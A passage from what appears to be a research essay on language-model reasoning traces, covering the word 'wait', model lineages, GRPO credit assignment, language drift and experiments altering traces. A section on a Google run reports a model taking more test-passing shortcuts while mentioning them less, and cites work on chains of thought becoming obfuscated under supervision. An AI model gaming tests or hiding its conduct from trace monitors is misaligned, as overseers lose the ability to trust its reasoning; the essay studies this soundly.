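Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. A d′ of 0 means that the word is unrelated to errors. After zero-RL, OLMo 3 had a hit rate of 73.7%, which converts to 0.63, and a false-alarm rate of 25.4%, which converts to −0.66. Its sensitivity was therefore

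d′ = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29

The base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%, for a d′ of 0.77. The model had already learned to use "wait" from its training data, but the word became a better sign of errors during reinforcement learning. The model also became more likely to use the word in general, so false alarms rose too.

For someone reading a trace, though, "wait" is only slightly more informative after training. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. At the base model's rates, about 21% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong. At the trained model's rates, about 24% would be, so most "waits" would still follow correct steps. The larger gain is in steps not followed by "wait", of which about 7% would be wrong with the base model and about 4% with the trained one.

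The improvement may not be typical. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, d′ for hesitation words of any kind rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 during reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.97 to 0.86, which could be chance. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which are probably easier to spot than a badly chosen method.

The study has wider limits too. Each of the released OLMo 3 series is a single training run, so another run with the same recipe might turn out differently. All the reinforcement learning used English mathematics with outcome rewards. The researchers also counted uses of a word rather than instances of reconsidering. They tried to measure reconsidering by having a language model label revisions, but the labels were unreliable. By the model's count, revisions fell from 26.0% of sentences to 12.9% under zero-RL, while in a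 small sample labelled by a panel of people, they rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. A second language model agreed with the people. The first model's unreliability is a problem for the structural comparisons of traces, which relied on language models for nearly all their labels.

### Galton's problem

How much weight to give the similarity between models depends on where they got "wait". Anthropologists faced the same problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of about 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. He found that certain marriage customs tended to occur together and argued that some gave rise to others. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples had arrived at their customs independently. Neighbours copy one another, and related peoples inherit customs from common ancestors. If ten villages inherited a custom from the same ancestor,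 they are closer to one observation than to ten. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the size of the loss. If every pair among n cases has a correlation of r, then for estimating an average they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. Seven unrelated models would count as seven. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, they would count as 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75. Nobody has measured the right r for reasoning models, but the formula shows how quickly moderate borrowing reduces an impressive number of examples.

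Galton's objection applies to Kou and colleagues' own count, because 17 of their 18 zero-RL runs started from Alibaba's Qwen models and only one from a Mistral model. "Wait" stayed absent in the Mistral run as well, which gives the result some support outside the Qwen family, but the evidence is still mostly about Qwen.

### Which models could have learned from one another?

The task explanation would gain a lot from models that developed the same kind of trace separately. For the main models in the structural comparisons, the public record looks like this:

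| Model | What its developers did | Could it have learned from other models' traces? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pretrained the base on web pages and e-books, then fine-tuned it on edited traces from R1-Zero | DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's traces, but some web pages held answers by OpenAI models |
| Models distilled from R1 | Fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples from R1's training process | Yes, from R1 |
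| Phi-4-Reasoning | Fine-tuned Phi-4, which didn't write "wait", on reasoning traces | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | Followed a recipe like R1's | Possibly |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuned a base model on examples they haven't published, then used reinforcement learning | Unknown |
| GPT-oss-120B | Have not disclosed the training or released a base model | Unknown |

R1 is the most important case because so many other models descend from it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, but accepted that the base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was on the web. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI models, and that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning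 traces. It doesn't say how many of those traces people had written.

The dates limit what R1 could have picked up this way. The base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. The OpenAI answers on those pages must therefore have come from ordinary models, which seldom explore or check. They could have taught the base model to set out its work in steps, but probably not to hesitate for pages. Other companies' models could also have influenced R1 through DeepSeek's staff, who may have had those models in mind when they edited R1-Zero's traces.

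It is less clear whether QwQ learned from R1. Alibaba released a preview version in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* already compares R1 with it, so the preview can't have learned from R1. But Lee and colleagues found the close structural similarity to R1 in the final version, QwQ-32B, which came out in March 2025, about six weeks after R1.

The way a model writes "wait" can hint at where it learned the word. Kou and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote it as "Wait," with a capital and a comma, 87% of the time, and QwQ did so 89% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B did so at most 10% of the time, and it used the word less than once per 1,000 tokens. The form shared by the first two models is weak evidence of a common source, because the comma is standard punctuation. But the contrast with GPT-oss-120B suggests that it either learned the word from a different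 source or that its use of "Wait," declined during training, as OLMo 3's did.

This leaves far fewer independent cases than models. R1 and the models distilled from it count as one. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3 can't count as separate discoveries, because Microsoft trained Phi-4-Reasoning on traces and Alibaba may have done the same with Qwen3. At most three lineages could be independent, those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, and the available evidence doesn't establish that any two of them are. OLMo 3 learned from all three, which makes the lineages even harder to separate.

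### Sameness without borrowing

Models that learn from the same human writing can also come to resemble one another without seeing each other's output. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave three base models from different developers the start of a helpful assistant's reply and had each model complete a metaphor on a given topic 100 times. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly chose a thief (85% and 76% of answers), while Llama 3.1 mostly chose a river (87%). With a plainer prompt, the answers varied much more.

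The researchers then tried to change which metaphors a model used by fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including a few dozen metaphors. Adding one example of an image the model already used often made that image dominant, accounting for 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. Adding one example of an image it rarely used had little effect, and adding one of an outlandish image, such as time as a sandwich, had none. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a sameness that pretraining has already created, but does not introduce it.

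That conclusion has a limit, because the model did learn the outlandish metaphor for time when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. Developers fine-tune reasoning models on hundreds of thousands of traces, many of which contain "wait" several times, so the result is consistent with the finding that 13 of 14 models acquired the word from such traces. The study also covered only five topics and one kind of sentence, which is a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general.

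The study still shows that separately trained models are not necessarily independent. Three developers' models could arrive at the shadow and the bridge without the developers copying one another. Even if DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI developed their traces separately, their models would have been trained on much the same worked solutions, forum posts and textbooks, which could make the traces similar.

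The best candidates for independent cases are zero-RL models whose base didn't write "wait", such as Open-Reasoner-Zero. Lee and colleagues' structural comparison of three reasoning models included none of these. But even these models may have learned from questions and answers before RL. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answer questions readily without any special prompt, as if they had already had some training as assistants. They suspect that Alibaba put complete questions and answers into the pretraining data of the mathematical versions. If Open-Reasoner-Zero plans, checks and backtracks in the same proportions as R1, it could have learned some of this from those answers, though not from traces full of "wait".

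## Does training reward a style of writing?

Reinforcement learning can change a model's wording even when the reward depends only on the final answer, as it did with OLMo 3's use of "wait". This happens because of how the training method assigns credit to the tokens of a trace.

### How credit reaches a phrase

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each trace an advantage equal to its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four traces for the pencil problem and only the first and last reach 10 packs. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) calculates the standard deviation over the whole group, so it is also 0.5, because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean.

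| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 |
| 3 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 |
| 4 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 |

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that an outcome reward gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Any filler in traces 1 and 4 therefore gets the same +1 as the multiplication. Conversely, *TACO* (2026) points out that a good step loses credit whenever a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

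Now suppose two of the four traces contain the idle phrase "Hmm, interesting". Its total credit depends on which two:

| Traces with the phrase | Total credit |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4, both right | +2 |
| 1 and 2, one right and one wrong | 0 |
| 2 and 3, both wrong | −2 |

If the phrase has no effect on the answer, these gains and losses cancel over many groups. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that with large groups, a token's average credit matches its own effect on the chance of success.

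This is true even of a phrase that usually accompanies success. Suppose the model writes "Great, that fits" only after a correct calculation, when 90% of its traces succeed. With the advantages above, the phrase's average advantage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8. But traces that continue from the same point without the phrase succeed just as often and have the same average, so training does not favor the phrase over the alternatives on average.

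A phrase that has no effect on success can still become common by chance, much as a neutral gene can spread through a small population. A training run has a limited number of groups, and the phrase may happen to appear more often in successful traces than in failed ones.

A phrase can also spread from problems where it is useful. If "wait" tends to lead to a check, and checks catch errors on hard problems, training rewards using the word there. The same model writes the traces for easy problems, so the habit may carry over to sums that need no checking. This could explain why OLMo 3's use of "wait" increased most on school arithmetic, though other explanations are possible.

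### Rewarding a way of working

Pang and Wang also tested whether a reward for answers can favour one method over another. They gave a Qwen model the code of a function that transforms a string of digits, together with an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The model could derive the digits from the code or guess whole strings and test them, and the reward did not depend on which method it used.

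After training, on problems like the ones it had practised, the model derived its answers in 85% of its traces and got about 90% right. On three harder sets of problems, it derived its answers less than half the time. On the hardest set, where the functions changed the length of the string, its accuracy was 6%. In most failures, the model guessed one string after another until it reached its length limit.

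Guessing gets less practical as the strings get longer, so the model dropped derivation where it would have helped most. The simplest explanation based on the task predicts the opposite. Pang and Wang then trained another model on a mix of the original problems and problems with only one possible input. This model used derivation almost twice as often as the first on the harder sets and was much more accurate on them. The form of the traces therefore depended on which problems the model was rewarded for solving. Gemini labelled the methods and counted everything except pure guesswork as derivation, so the figures cannot show finer differences in style.

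### Length limits and the starting model

An idle phrase does affect the answer if it uses up the available space. Suppose trace 4 repeats "let me double-check" until it reaches the length limit without answering. The rewards are now 1, 0, 0 and 0, so trace 1 has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The phrase loses credit because it prevented a correct answer. Kou and colleagues had to rule out this effect when the "waits" they had planted in a small model disappeared during training.

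GRPO can also favour padding. The version in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token in a correct trace gets 0.01 if the trace has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000. Penalties are divided in the same way, so padding a wrong trace weakens the penalty on each of its tokens. This version therefore favours short traces when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong. Pang and Wang mention later versions of GRPO that address biases of this kind.

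Some developers penalise trace length directly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, found evidence that this makes traces more faithful, using a test that puts a hint in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. Anwar and colleagues found that training for shorter traces lowered the traces' ratings for coverage and legibility. Both findings could be right, because a short trace can acknowledge a hint and still leave out steps.

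The full GRPO method also penalises a model for moving away from the model it started as. Training then aims for roughly the highest value of

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model often wrote "Hmm", dropping the word has a cost. If it never did, adopting the word has one. The penalty therefore protects whatever style the model had before, and favours readable prose only if the starting model wrote readably.

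### When nothing rewards readable prose

An outcome reward is the same for a clear trace and a garbled one, provided that both end in the same answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied what this allows. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer, and language drift is movement away from the way people write. Sullivan and Koller define it as

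language drift = average over questions of D(H, M)

where H is the set of probabilities with which people would write each possible trace and answer, M is the model's set, and D is the measure used earlier to compare shares of steps. If people would write a particular trace with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.02, that trace contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.02), or about 0.46. The contribution grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero.

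They prove that a model trained with an outcome reward can keep giving correct answers while its traces drift without limit from human writing. Fine-tuning limits this drift because its examples tie the wording to a fixed target. These results describe how much drift each kind of training allows, but don't predict how far a real model will drift.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that traces can't be made easier to monitor without harming performance, but the proof doesn't establish that. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the model's drift is infinite by this definition, even if it writes every trace in perfect English.

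Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model must either write different traces or give the usual ones a new meaning. However, a trace that differs from what most people would write can still be easy to read, as a clear solution to a difficult problem often is.

They trained three small base models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba, on school arithmetic problems. Each model was fine-tuned on worked solutions in five runs and trained with a variant of GRPO in five others, for 30 runs in all. To measure how easy the traces were to follow, they cut each trace at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three other small models, the readers, guess its final answer without seeing the question. A reader scored a point if its guess matched the trace's final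 answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the readers were the models from the other four runs with the same base model and kind of training.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
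| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

A negative gap means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. The gaps combine the results from all ten cutting points, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their exact values. The signs were the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, but it often gave the right answer and then kept inventing new questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn. These results fit Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. But the three models also differ in other ways, and only one of them did not drift.

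In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", mistaking the price of the grooming for the price of the dog, but still reached the right answer of $70. In the examples that Sullivan and Koller print, this version of Llama also repeatedly uses the frame "The number of … is", often to restate facts from the question. The reward didn't require that wording, so if these examples are typical, an outcome reward can leave a model with a stock phrase of its own.

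They also show a weakness in the measure. A trace that first restates the facts puts its calculations later, so a reader who sees only the first half gets fewer of them, even if every sentence is clear. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect wordiness. The readers were also very small models, which may have done better with the fine-tuned traces because those traces resembled familiar textbook solutions.

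Each set of five sister runs started from the same base model and trained on the same problems for the same reward. Yet the Llama and Gemma runs were worse at following one another's traces after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Rewarding correct answers seems to have made them diverge, so it poorly explains why different companies' models produce similar traces, unless those models already shared much of their style. Qwen's runs, which mostly used abilities they already had, were better at following one another's traces after reinforcement learning.

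Larger models sometimes produce much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reprint part of a GPT-5 trace, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably lowered performance, so text that people can't read may still help the model. Many traces remain readable, probably more because of the writing that models start from than because of the outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would slow any drift away from that writing.

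### Rewards for the text itself

Developers can also reward the form of a trace directly. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between set tags, and later rewarded the share of words in the target language. The tags mark where the reasoning begins and ends, and the language reward affects word choice throughout. Neither reward depends on whether one step follows from another. DeepSeek relied largely on edited examples for R1's conversational tone and readable layout.

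GRPO can turn a small difference in style reward into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all four pencil traces are correct, so each earns 1 for accuracy, and the reward adds the share of words in the target language. If the shares are 100%, 90%, 90% and 100%, the totals are 2, 1.9, 1.9 and 2. Their mean is 1.95 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. A trace with one word in ten in the wrong language is therefore penalized as much as a wrong answer was in the first example.

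Without the language reward, all four advantages would be zero. An advantage of zero does not change a token's probability, as *DRACO* (2026) explains, so the model would learn nothing from the question. A style reward can therefore determine the whole update on questions that a model always gets right. When some answers are wrong, a small difference in style has much less effect, because the differences in accuracy dominate the standard deviation.

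Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence that controlling a model's language harms its performance. This is weak support because the reward barely affected scores in DeepSeek's test. Sullivan and Koller themselves doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

### A penalty that changed the words

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

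Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The accident happened in a small training run that was "not part of any production model", so it did not shape Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google compared the start and end of the run:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
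| Words about shortcuts in its traces | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Shortcuts probably became more common, although counting only the words about them would suggest that they had become much rarer. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. By the end, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer words about them.

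An invented group of traces shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a set of tests and loses 0.5 if its trace mentions a shortcut:

| Trace | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem properly and fails | 0 | −1.41 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | +1.41 |

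A proper solution that passed the tests would also earn 1. But on a problem the model can rarely solve properly, the easiest way to raise the reward is to keep using the shortcut and stop mentioning it. Training makes higher-scoring text more likely, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the trace. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions in the first one. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a reward for passing tests can encourage them anyway. The evidence also comes from comparing small runs rather than from a planned experiment.

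Even so, the case shows that a reward can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. This only partly supports the reward explanation. The penalty made one kind of statement rarer in traces that already had a structure, so the case doesn't show that reward created the usual sequence of planning, doubting and checking.

OpenAI had already found that training a model so that its traces meet particular criteria may improve performance in the short run, but doesn't remove all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. It recommends against applying strong training pressure to the traces of its most advanced models.

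Training may still shape how a model writes its traces when the penalty applies only to the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to write innocent-looking traces even when the training monitor sees only the final output. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start writing its traces the same way. And because the output depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so that training reinforces both.

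## Does the form of a trace help the model reach the answer?

The form of a trace may help the model reach the answer whether the model learned it by copying or through reward, just as a copied layout helps people do long division. Researchers test this by changing the wording, the order of the steps or the stated content of traces and measuring accuracy. People who argue about whether traces "matter" often don't distinguish between these changes. In the pencil trace, deleting "Wait" changes only the wording, moving the check of 9 packs ahead of the subtraction changes the order, and writing 511 instead of 115 changes the content.

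The experiments also differ in when they make the change. Some train a model on altered traces and then let it write freely, which shows what the training examples must contain. Others interfere as the model writes, and so show what it needs at that point to reach the answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested wording, order and content in training. They took 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, altered them in different ways, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B on each version. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

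| What changed | Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| | None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Nothing | Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Wording | All reasoning markers removed | 63.0% |
| Order | All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Content | Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Content | 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Content | All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Content and links between steps | All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

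Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Most of the table supports this conclusion, but the collapse to 2.7% does not.

Small differences in the table mean little. Two of the four problem sets have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single answer changes those scores by about three points. The score was also lower after removing a fifth of the markers (62.3%) than after removing half (65.9%), which is probably chance. Shuffling lowered the score by about ten points, and this result is more reliable because the drop occurred on all four sets.

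### Taking out "wait"

A model can also lose its markers while it is working. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, set the scores of certain words so low that the model would almost never choose them. Their list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also everyday words such as "but", "check" and "now". For comparison, they prompted the same models to skip the trace. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the results were:

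| Model | Normal trace | Words banned | Change in length with words banned | Prompted to skip the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% | 20.0% |

QwQ got only two more answers right out of 150, so the ban made no clear difference to accuracy. Skipping the trace made a large difference, but that comparison isn't quite fair. Wang and colleagues gave the models less room in that condition, and QwQ ignored the prompt and still wrote about 8,000 tokens.

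The models kept checking their work after the marker words were banned, so they did not need those words in order to check. In one example, Qwen3-32B still noticed a false root and tested its result in both of the original equations. When it could use the words, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

Wang and colleagues found that three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models did worse than the large one without these words, losing more than 12 points on the same competition, though they did about as well as it did on easier problems. A distilled model may have learned "wait" as the cue to start a check, and so check less without it. But these models are also smaller, so either difference could explain the drop. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making similar words less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reduced accuracy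 very little at any of five levels of difficulty and made each response about 1,000 tokens shorter. So distillation doesn't always make a model depend on the words, at least on problems easier than those of the competition.

The same researchers found that inserting one "wait" made another about 100 times more likely over the next 20 positions. Some of the word's frequency therefore comes from its earlier appearances rather than from anything in the problem.

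Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, used a language model to reword training traces, instructing it to keep every calculation, dead end and check. For example, "Wait, actually the formula is" became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is". They then trained Qwen3-8B by self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see a worked example guides another copy that can't. The trained model scored 59.2% on two competitions when the examples were ordinary traces and 59.5% when half of those traces were reworded, a difference of about two right answers out of 720. Wang and Peng got larger gains by also changing the instructions and by using short solutions in place of some traces, so those gains are weak evidence about the effect of wording.

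### Checking an answer that is already there

If models keep checking without the words, the checks themselves may be useful. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a trace first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and had a language model mark every point where a possible answer appeared. People judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

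More than 90% of the time, the next answer was the same as the one before, or at least equally right. For most models, a right answer followed a wrong one in less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also did more of this rechecking on easy problems than on hard ones, as Qwen3 did with school arithmetic.

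Kang and colleagues then stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector detected an answer. This cut token use by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They call this drop modest, but on the easiest set of problems the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector may have caused some of these errors by treating an intermediate result as an answer. Still, a check can be worthwhile even if it usually confirms the answer.

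The "first try" in the title covers everything before the first answer, which can include a lot of doubt, such as abandoned approaches and corrected steps. The study therefore shows that going back over a finished answer adds little, but it doesn't show how much the earlier checks contribute.

### Putting the steps in the wrong order

Shuffling all the steps removed the benefit of training on traces, even though every step was still there and the final written solution was intact. A model trained on shuffled traces learned the vocabulary and length of the genre but not the problem-solving method. More than 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

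Deleting steps had a similar effect. After training on traces with two-thirds of the steps missing, the model used reasoning markers 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but it scored 53.5%, slightly below the original's score. These are the clearest cases of a model writing in the style of a reasoning trace without becoming more accurate. They also count against the idea that any long, hesitant text helps a model reach the answer.

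But the experiment doesn't show that the usual order is the best one, because shuffling puts a step that uses a number ahead of the step that works it out, and no solver could follow that order. A fairer test of whether the usual order is a convention would compare two workable orders, such as checking each step as it comes and leaving all the checks to the end.

### Getting the numbers wrong

The digits experiment seems to show that a model can learn from traces full of nonsense until the very last correct digit disappears. Simple arithmetic suggests a less surprising explanation. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of replacement by a random digit from 0 to 9. One replacement in ten will happen to be right, so the correct digit appears with probability

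0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most common, and a model that learns which token is likeliest can recover it. Once every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 0.1 and there is nothing left to learn. If the replacements extended to the final solutions, the model would also have learned to give random answers, which alone could explain the score of 2.7%.

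The result shows that training tolerates a lot of random error, but not that a model can solve a problem using wrong numbers, because the trained models wrote new traces for the test and Li, Cao and colleagues didn't corrupt those. The traces with wrong final answers are similarly limited as evidence, since a trace can be mostly right and go wrong near the end.

Other evidence suggests that the numbers in a trace matter most in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a model's traces had little effect on performance. Replacing entire numbers with single special tokens that a person couldn't read worked slightly better than ordinary text for multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse on a task with larger numbers to store. The model needed somewhere to keep its intermediate results, but their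 form mattered less.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group produced the strongest evidence that content can be irrelevant. In ordinary language it is hard to say exactly when a trace is valid, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a standard search method called A\*. The method gives each cell a score:

score = steps taken from the start + estimated steps to the goal

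The estimate ignores walls and adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 4 + 7 = 11. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Its trace lists each cell it adds or explores, and a program can check every line.

The researchers trained small models of 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the solutions, another saw each maze's real trace and solution, and a third saw each maze with a trace from some other maze. They later fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes, with the traces written out in English. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each one solved:

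| Type of maze | Small: solutions only | Small: correct traces | Small: swapped traces | Qwen3-8B: solutions only | Qwen3-8B: correct traces | Qwen3-8B: swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Similar (Kruskal's method) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
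| Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Scattered walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The small models did about as well with traces swapped in from other mazes as with the correct traces, and far better with either than with none. When the researchers trained on mazes with scattered walls instead, models given swapped traces did much better on new mazes of that type than models given correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%), and a second run with different starting weights gave a similar result. The benefit seemed to come from consistency, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces often did worse than models trained on either kind alone.

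Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of scattered-wall mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of the model's right answers with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Qwen3-8B did better on all five types of maze when trained on correct traces than on swapped ones, by nearly 23 points on mazes with long corridors. On four of the five, training on swapped traces was also worse than training without traces. These results seem to differ from those for the small models, though Valmeekam and colleagues call the two largely consistent. They stress that models trained on swapped traces can do much better than the original model, which solved only 1.3% of mazes of the training type. But training on solutions alone also produced such an improvement. They acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes, which would make its traces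 less necessary.

The small-model result may not apply to a system like R1. The small models were trained without human language and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, so "close this cell" had no meaning for them beyond the mazes. A swapped trace is wrong about the maze it is paired with but right about which cells are neighbours and how distance works, which a model trained from scratch has to learn. A pretrained model has less need to learn such things and is better able to use a trace that fits the problem. However, Valmeekam and colleagues cite Bhambri and others, who found a similar disconnect in pretrained models that answered questions, so the effect may not be confined to mazes. The safe conclusion is that traces don't have to make sense to improve accuracy, though sensible ones worked better in the larger maze model.

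### The trace as stored state

These results are easier to reconcile if a trace is a place to store work and not an account of it. This is the proposal that Levy and colleagues call State over Tokens. They write the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

S₀ is the user's question, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Levy and colleagues call the text a state because only the text carries over from one step to the next. Like a saved game, it has to contain what is needed to continue, but it needn't record how the model got there.

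On this view, a number that later steps need should matter much more than the words around it, and steps should fail if they come before the results they depend on. A trace can also leave out most of the work, just as a program could calculate two Catalan numbers at a time and write down only the second. The experiments on wording, shuffled steps and arithmetic are all consistent with this view.

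The swapped mazes fit that explanation less well, because a trace from an unrelated maze helped the small models even though it can't store progress on the current one. One possible reason, which Levy and colleagues mention, is that each extra token slightly increases the computation a transformer can do, whatever the token is. The strings of dots that Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman studied may have worked this way. So a trace might help by storing results, by allowing more computation, or both, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

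Levy and colleagues also argue that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering. Their examples show that this is possible, but not that it is common. A state can also be an explanation. For example, a shopkeeper's ledger stores the running total and shows where it came from. A model that learned from people's written working may well store 115 as "115" because that is how people write it.

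### Does a longer trace mean a harder problem?

If a trace stores necessary work, harder problems should usually need longer traces. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* with the small maze model, using the number of A\* operations as an exact measure of difficulty. Trace length correlated almost perfectly with difficulty on new mazes of the type the model had trained on (a rank correlation of 0.98, according to Valmeekam and colleagues), but the correlation was only 0.02 on mazes with scattered walls.

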